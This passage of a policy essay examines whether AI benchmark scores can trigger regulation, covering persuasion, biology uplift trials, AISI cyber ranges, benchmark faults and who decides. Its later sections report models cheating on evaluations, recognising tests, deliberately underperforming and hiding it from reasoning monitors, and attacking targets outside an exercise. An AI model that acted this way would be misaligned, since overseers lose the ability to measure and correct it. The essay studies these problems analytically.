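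For persuasion, comparing AI with people measures the harmful ability itself, as long as the test compares how persuasive they are rather than how humanlike the AI seems. The comparison still doesn't measure reach. People rarely give a stranger 14 minutes of attention unless they are paid, and the researchers point out that exposure may matter more than skill. A threshold set at parity with an expert may also be too late. Even the slowed-down AI, which only tied with the coached debaters, could hold thousands of conversations at once, and no campaign can hire thousands of champion debaters.

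Impersonation and persuasion also call for different responses. If the danger is impersonation, a label saying "this is an AI" removes most of it. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that such labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. A law that required disclosure once an AI passed a Turing test would therefore do little to reduce its power to persuade.

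### From virology questions to laboratory work

In biology, whether a machine resembles a person doesn't matter, so the useful comparisons are with experts on knowledge and with novices on practical work. These comparisons have given very different impressions.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. On the 107 questions that don't need images, experts scored 21.1 per cent, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developers rank their own model among the best performers. Leading models already beat experts on such tests in 2025. That December, AISI reported that some systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on biology and chemistry knowledge and were making advanced laboratory expertise accessible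 to laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

A model could outscore the expert virologists on this test by answering only a quarter of the questions correctly, so "better than an expert virologist" is less alarming than it sounds. The questions test knowledge, and making a virus also takes practical skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models enable laypeople to do skilled laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks, participants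 worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and equipment but no instructions.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

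There were some signs that the models helped. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells more often than the others (69 per cent against 55 per cent) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might instead have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter.

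So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect anything but a very large effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting this. On this evidence, a rule that applied only if uplift was proven would not take effect, but a rule that applied unless the developer could rule out a doubling would, because the interval extends well above 2.

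The result still seriously weakens the case for treating test scores as a measure of danger. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them. They expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no increase close to that size.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, but a novice doesn't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist could probably get much more out of the same models, so a high virology score may be better evidence that a model could help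 a state weapons programme than that it could help an amateur.

These results don't show what the models of late 2026 can do. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39-day trial, and participants mostly used older models. Specialised biology systems have since become better at analysing sequences, a task on which the participants' models failed them. Users may have improved as well. In the trial, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to look at, and their training in using models lasted only four hours. The researchers warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. In some ways, though, it was easier than real life, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or join the steps into one project.

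No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. A regulator deciding today would have to choose between current test scores, which don't measure danger, and an outdated trial that comes much closer to doing so.

### Breaking into a simulated network

Hacking tests can come closer to the harm than biology tests, because the attack and its target are both software. To test hacking, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker must steal data from a protected internal database by finding weaknesses, taking passwords and moving from machine to machine. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and a model can use up to 100 million tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

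Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it did so in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The table includes results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which AISI published in December.

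| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
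| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model that succeeds in three out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and for six out of ten the range is about 26 to 88 per cent. AISI had earlier recorded two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If a law had set its threshold at three in ten, GPT-5.5 would have been below that threshold in the first report but not in the second.

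The estimate of 20 human hours doesn't measure danger either. It conveys how much work the attack involves, but AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard. The estimate also doesn't show how many people could do the work at all, which matters more for deciding whether a model adds to the threat.

The Last Ones was much easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model started inside the network, nobody was watching for intruders, there were no defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alert. These conditions make a 30 per cent success rate hard to interpret. An attacker who tries three times on an undefended network has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³), but on a defended network the first failure might alert the security team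 and end the attack.

AISI designed Zero Energy to be a harder target. It had stronger security, including automated protection on individual machines, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that it took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

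A model's result on one test can be a poor predictor of its result on another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the range The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy. A regulator who relied on The Last Ones would have rated the model near the top of the scale, leaving little room to distinguish it from the much stronger models that followed.

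Even Zero Energy was easier than many real targets. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services or security team, and one of Windows's built-in protections was off for technical reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to fix the router problem and test models from both outside and inside the network.

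Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. The missing safeguards may not matter for long, since he expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027.

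Results on real products support the same conclusion. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra current, off-the-shelf software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence because nobody designed the targets for a test.

A governance trigger based on a Turing-style test would have fired before the danger from AI hacking appeared, and would not have tracked its growth. When GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test in March 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing 73 per cent of them.

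A threshold at the level of the best human hackers might fail in the opposite way, by firing too late, because a model with mediocre skills can do a lot of damage if it runs without pause and costs very little. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attacks were just faster, cheaper and more persistent.

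### Which comparison fits which harm

Whether matching humans on a test predicts danger depends largely on how people are involved in the harm. If the machine does harm by affecting the person it talks to, a test that puts people in that position can measure the danger. If it does harm by helping its user, the danger depends on how much better the user does with its help, and comparing the machine with an expert is only a rough guide to that. If it attacks a computer system on its own, the most informative result is whether the attack works, and comparing it with humans mainly helps to show whether criminals could have done the same without it.

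| Harm | Turing-style test | Comparison with people at the relevant task |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fraud | Measures the ability directly | Little to add, except for tests of imitating a particular person |
| Persuasion | Weak proxy, and may favour the less persuasive version of a model | Measures the ability directly, but not how many people it would reach |
| Attachment to an acknowledged AI | Weak proxy | Little use, since the harm varies mainly with the user |
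| Helping a novice make a pathogen | No information | Weak proxy if the comparison is with experts on written questions, much better if it is between novices with and without the model |
| Specialised biological design | No information | Weak proxy, because such a tool may do things that no person can |
| Cyberattacks | No information | Weak proxy, because cheap and persistent attacks can be dangerous below expert level |

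Abilities tend to rise together in large general-purpose models, so one that matches people broadly is plausibly dangerous in several of these ways, and a high score is a fair reason to look more closely. But the connection can be weak. GPT-4.5 could pass for human when models were still poor hackers, and models that beat virologists on written tests gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. If a government can test for a particular harm directly, it will learn more that way than by inferring the harm from a general score.

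Neither kind of comparison measures what a model will do without being asked. A test of hacking skill would not have shown that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, and two models with the same score could differ completely in what they do unasked.

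## Can a score be trusted once a rule depends on it?

A school that loses funding over poor exam results has a reason to teach to the exam, so its results may rise even if its pupils learn no more. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Test-based triggers for AI have the same problem, except that developers have reasons to push some scores up and others down.

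High scores on general tests help to sell a model. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), advertises 98 per cent on a very hard mathematics test, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and a perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench. Developers sometimes want to look strong even at dangerous tasks, because companies that defend networks will pay for a model that finds flaws. But hardly anyone would pay more for a model because it was better at coaching a novice through making a pathogen. And if a law delayed the release of any model that did well on ExploitBench, developers would have a strong reason to prefer a lower score. They don't always act on such incentives. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical even though this brought delays and costly safeguards.

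A developer can bias its scores without cheating by checking the results it dislikes more carefully than the ones it likes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the benchmark's games puzzled the company, which then found that two settings made a large difference. That explanation may be correct. But a developer has no commercial reason to investigate a low score on a weapons test if a high score would bring an audit.

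### One model, two harnesses

Those settings belong to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. In ARC-AGI-3, a model gets no instructions and has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports Astra's scores on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for this.

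| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If a law required an audit for scores of 80 per cent or more, whether it applied to Astra would depend on the harness used. If the threshold were 50 per cent, Astra would cross it at every setting of the Provider Adapter but at only three of the six settings of the Standard harness. Higher spending cannot explain the gap, since the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000.

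ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with the features its developer built for it. The higher score matters more for safety, since criminals would use those features too. But ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so outside testers who want the highest score have to rely on the company the rule is meant to restrain.

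The two harnesses also confused the press. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. That made Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's. On the same harness it was about eight times as high, which is still a very large improvement.

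### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A score can also depend on how testers treat a model that cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained hidden material that revealed how METR would grade its work. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the table shows what each result would mean under a law that required an audit at 40 hours.

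| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the estimate reach 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

The result also depends on how much proof the law requires. If the law applied only when the whole confidence interval was above 40 hours, neither of the first two readings would trigger an audit of Sol. If it applied unless the whole interval was below 40 hours, the second reading would trigger an audit, and the first would depend on whether its upper end was really 39.9 or 40.1.

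METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A 40-hour threshold would be hard to apply even to a model that didn't cheat, because any estimate near 40 hours is an extrapolation from shorter tasks. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model will do, but it could badly mislead a safety regulator. If a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks honestly but cheats on 30 of those, METR would give it a score of 40. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold would then benefit from leaving its model's cheating uncorrected. Counting cheating as success is no better, because a model that finds the answer to a week-long task hasn't shown that it can do a week's work. Excluding the runs with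 cheating is the most honest way to treat the missing evidence, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

In the end, METR relied on judgement. It concluded from other test results supplied by OpenAI, and from the general trend in AI, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a regulator could not have reached it from the time horizon alone.

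### Faults in the tests

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks a model to fix 500 real problems in public software and then runs hidden checks on each fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, which made those problems extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or person. The most common fault was that the hidden checks required details the instructions never mentioned, such as the name of a function, and so rejected working fixes.

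About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the test, are faulty. If they really were impossible, a model could score at most about 84 per cent without cheating, however capable it was. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

Models could also score too high, because the problems and their official solutions were public and had ended up in training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If a law had set its threshold at 90 per cent, a model that was excellent at programming but had never seen the problems would probably have stayed below it, while a weaker model that had memorised enough answers could have crossed it.

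OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some checks were too strict, and others were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. A legislature that had followed OpenAI's advice would have had to replace its test twice. OpenAI says that results like these inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so the faults could affect safety decisions even without a law.

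Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes similar trouble with a mathematics test that expert mathematicians had written and checked. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Such corrections could move a model's score across a legal threshold without any change to the model. A law that names a test should specify the version and whether regulators must rescore earlier models when a new version appears.

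### Models that recognise a test

The claim that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the results. Apollo put Astra in six invented situations that gave it a chance to deceive or sabotage, and read the reasoning it wrote before acting. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness that it was being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. At the next level down, the figure was 41.1 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5.

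The "half the time" figure therefore applies to one set of tests at one setting. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of them. Neither figure includes cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that it had, so the true rates could be higher.

A score may be misleading because models may behave better when they think someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 was less likely to take covert actions in samples where it showed awareness of the test, and concluded that its good behaviour partly depended on this awareness. The correlation doesn't prove this, because some situations may both look more like tests and give the model less reason to deceive anyone. But a regulator can't assume that this explains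 the result.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one in five chance that a model would misbehave in real use. It runs a test that would expose 80 per cent of such models if they believed the situation was real. A clean result cuts the chance to about 5 per cent. If a misbehaving model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, the test exposes only 40 per cent of such models, and a clean result cuts the chance to about 13 per cent. If it always recognises the test, a clean result leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

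Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was well behaved, because it so often recognised the tests and the testing period was so short. In one situation, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make a bad result less informative. In difficult hacking exercises that AISI simulated, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and it often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that no real system was at risk, the attacks are weaker evidence of how it would act when one was. AISI hasn't established whether this was the case. It also notes that other models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits, so a model's belief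 that nothing is real gives little assurance that real systems are safe.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A rule triggered at 80 per cent would therefore have missed it. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its reasoning detected less than 11 per cent of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance but not that it chooses to. Still, OpenAI accepts that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

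This makes a clean record harder to interpret. METR found Sol's obvious cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved much less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and was much better at hiding its reasoning when told to. The test results alone can't rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection, though better training could easily explain both differences.

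### Fresh tests and outside testers

One remedy for memorised answers is to use questions that no model has seen, and some evidence suggests that this works. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and none of the models it checked could reproduce a complete official solution word for word. On one ExploitBench cybersecurity task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then solved the task by recalling a different published flaw. But it kept its lead over Sol on OpenAI's test of newer flaws, so memory can't explain all of that lead.

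A private test can still be flawed, however. Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, yet many were wrong. Privacy may have let the errors last longer, because fewer people could check the problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, an arrangement that would be hard to defend if the score determined whether OpenAI needed a licence. Private tests can also leak clues to their answers. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, which it has since retired, early versions of a model used a label that the testers had left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

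Independent testers can partly address the problem of the developer's incentives if they have enough access. METR had access to Sol's full reasoning and to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's. Without access to a model's reasoning, testers may be unable to tell how far to trust a clean result.

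Testers also need time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and only two of them with fast access to its full reasoning. AISI did not finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks. METR thinks that even generous access before release would not show whether a model had learned to evade its developer's monitors, because testers would have to study the company's internal systems. A law that exempted models from further duties after a clean result would need to give testers far more access than any of these evaluations had.

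Evaluators' independence is also limited. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report, and the company could legally block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A licensed auditor of the kind California has proposed would need a stronger right to publish.

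### Margins, repeats and inconclusive results

A safety margin sets the threshold below the level of concern to allow for measurement error. The upper end of METR's first interval for Sol was about three and a half times the estimate, so if 40 hours were the dangerous level, a regulator might act at ten. Sol, at 11.3 hours, would then trigger the rule, and so would Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon Transformer describes as roughly the same. Acting this early may be acceptable if the response is an audit.

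But a margin can only cover an error if someone can estimate its size. METR's highest reading for Sol was about 24 times its lowest. A trigger that allowed for that gap would have to be set at about an hour and 40 minutes, a level that leading models passed long ago. It would be better to decide in advance how to count cheating. And nobody knows what margin would make up for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

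Repeated testing has a similar limit. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a misbehaving model, only about 8 per cent of such models would get through five independent runs. But a model that recognises that kind of test every time will get through however many times it is run. More runs on the Standard harness would likewise have made Astra's figure more precise, but no closer to 99.9 per cent.

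It is more useful to vary the harness, wording and setting between runs, and investigate when a score moves a long way. Testers should also retest a model when its tools improve, since Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score tripled without a new model. In another check, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks. Astra produced 53 per cent fewer serious warning flags than Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer once OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned being tested. Stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though unstated awareness could still have contributed.

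The remaining option is to treat an inconclusive result as a pass, as OpenAI did when it couldn't rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where its models look less capable than they are because they refuse some questions. To correct for this, it also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a success. The table gives Astra's results on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on how well experts did.

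| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct changed the outcome of the third test. The test has 60 questions, so the figures work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting all 16 refusals as correct is generous, but Astra got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or about 86 per cent. If it had done equally well on the questions it refused, its score would still have been above the threshold. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

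With this way of counting, a developer can't lower a model's score by training it to refuse more test questions. A regulator could treat cheating the same way, at least until the developer supplied a version of the model that would attempt the tasks honestly. A more direct solution already exists for refusals. OpenAI gave some of its harder biology tests to a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and reported whichever version's score was higher. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter cells, for example, the ordinary version scored 0.42 and the version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, so refusals had lowered the score very little. The threshold was 0.75.

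Evaluation awareness is harder to handle in this way. A law could treat a result as inconclusive if there is any sign that the model recognised the test. That would be tolerable if the first response were more testing, with a deadline and fuller access for the testers. If the response were a ban on release, the law would need to set a limit on awareness, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure awareness that doesn't show in a model's output.

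## Who decides that a threshold is crossed, and do they act?

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so somebody has to interpret them. Somebody also has to carry out the response, and this may be a different body, as with the evaluators and federal judges in the bill Anthropic has proposed.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
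| Developer | Knows the model best and can restrict it within hours | Pays for any delay but bears only part of any harm |
| Hired auditor | Can apply one standard to several companies | Relies on the developer for fees and access |
| State body | Can compel a developer to act and answers to the public | May lack information or decide for political reasons |
| Treaty body | Can bind rivals in different countries | May be slow, or stuck when one member objects |
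| Expert panel | Both sides of a dispute may trust it | Has no power of its own, and may rule only on cases that others bring |

The developer's conflict of interest can be large. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion, and a delay costing $1 billion would prevent that damage. Society should want the delay. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected loss is $500 million, so it would do better financially by releasing the model without the delay.

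A developer can also act without telling anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew covert limits on its model Claude Fable 5's abilities after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Even if such limits are sensible, keeping them secret prevents outsiders from challenging them.

An auditor has less reason to favour the developer, unless the developer can hire someone more lenient next time. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors and paying them from an industry-wide levy. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on model controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

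A state body can give orders, but it needs information about AI models to know what to order. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). A government that does not compel disclosure has to rely on what developers volunteer and what others happen to report.

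For a treaty body, much depends on the voting rule. Suppose five states sit on its council, and each independently votes to act in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 10 per cent where it isn't. If a majority is enough, the council acts on about 94 per cent of real dangers and fewer than 1 per cent of harmless models. If every state has a veto, it acts on only 33 per cent of real dangers. Real states don't vote independently, and rivals may refuse to join unless each has a veto. A council with vetoes could have the power to bind every leading developer but seldom agree to use it.

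### Automatic and discretionary responses

A legislature can limit the decider's discretion by making the response automatic. Companion bills in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety review process is running. The restrictions would apply without anyone having to find that a particular model was dangerous. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both bills are still in committee.

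The pause would start automatically, but its end would depend on how quickly the government set up the review process. Officials who wanted a longer pause could delay setting it up. An automatic response also can't take account of special circumstances, such as hospitals already relying on a model that has crossed the threshold.

Giving officials discretion solves that problem but exposes the decision to lobbying. A developer will lobby hardest when a restriction would cost it most, likely when its model is unusually capable. Officials who are unsure or want to avoid a fight can then do nothing, and the model goes on sale.

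A law could combine an automatic rule with official judgment. Any model that reached the threshold would be held back from release for, say, 30 days, and officials could extend the hold if they gave reasons. An official who was slow or afraid to decide would delay a model by a month at most, and the developer would know in advance how long it might have to wait. This works only if 30 days is long enough to study the model, and if the model is not already dangerous while it is still inside the company.

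### Milestones that nobody had to act on

OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that the popular version of the Turing test had gone "whooshing by", and that many people at the company found it "a little strange how much daily life just kept going". The company did not say which system had passed or when, and nobody had the job of recording this.

No rule required anyone to act on the test result, so no trigger failed here. The lack of disruption also doesn't show that the systems were harmless. OpenAI inferred that daily life would stay surprisingly constant even as AI advanced quickly, and it argued that models about as capable as those of the time needed little extra regulation. It had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and eight months later its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

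Researchers disagree about whether AI has reached some milestones. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026, answers yes. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across several fields, but not perfection or mastery of every task, according to a summary by the Czech news site EuroZprávy.cz. If it required expert knowledge of every subject, Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would have lacked it. They don't think it requires goals of one's own either, because an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Their evidence includes GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in Jones and Bergen's test and gold-medal performances in mathematical olympiads.

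In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that good performance on individual tasks is not enough to show general intelligence. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI so that existing models qualify.

EuroZprávy.cz also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the survey came out eleven months before the comment, and someone could doubt that scaling alone would produce AGI but accept that other advances had since done so. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to inconsistent definitions, fear of being replaced and commercial interests.

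If a law had required a pause once AI reached human-level intelligence, each side in a dispute over whether that had happened could have found a respectable expert to testify. Chen and colleagues would have said the pause was overdue. A lawyer for the developer could have called Marcus, or cited GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 on the AGI scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues. The court would have had to supply the definition that the legislature had left out.

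### A word that now covers everything

"Superintelligence" used to be a possible name for a threshold far above human level. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes President Trump's adoption of the phrase as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On 29 September 2026 the president signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

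Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* includes the full text of the order. Section 3 gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so under the order, software that recommends films counts as super intelligence.

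The word therefore can't mark a threshold in federal documents, because under the order's definition a ban on "super intelligence" would appear to cover spam filters. The order changes no statute, so Congress can easily avoid the problem by defining the word itself in legislation. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence would need their own definition.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of the most advanced systems. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the word might become useful again. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and no published version seems to have appeared.

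### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known trigger based on human-level AI was a term in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its "pre-AGI" technology. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), those rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

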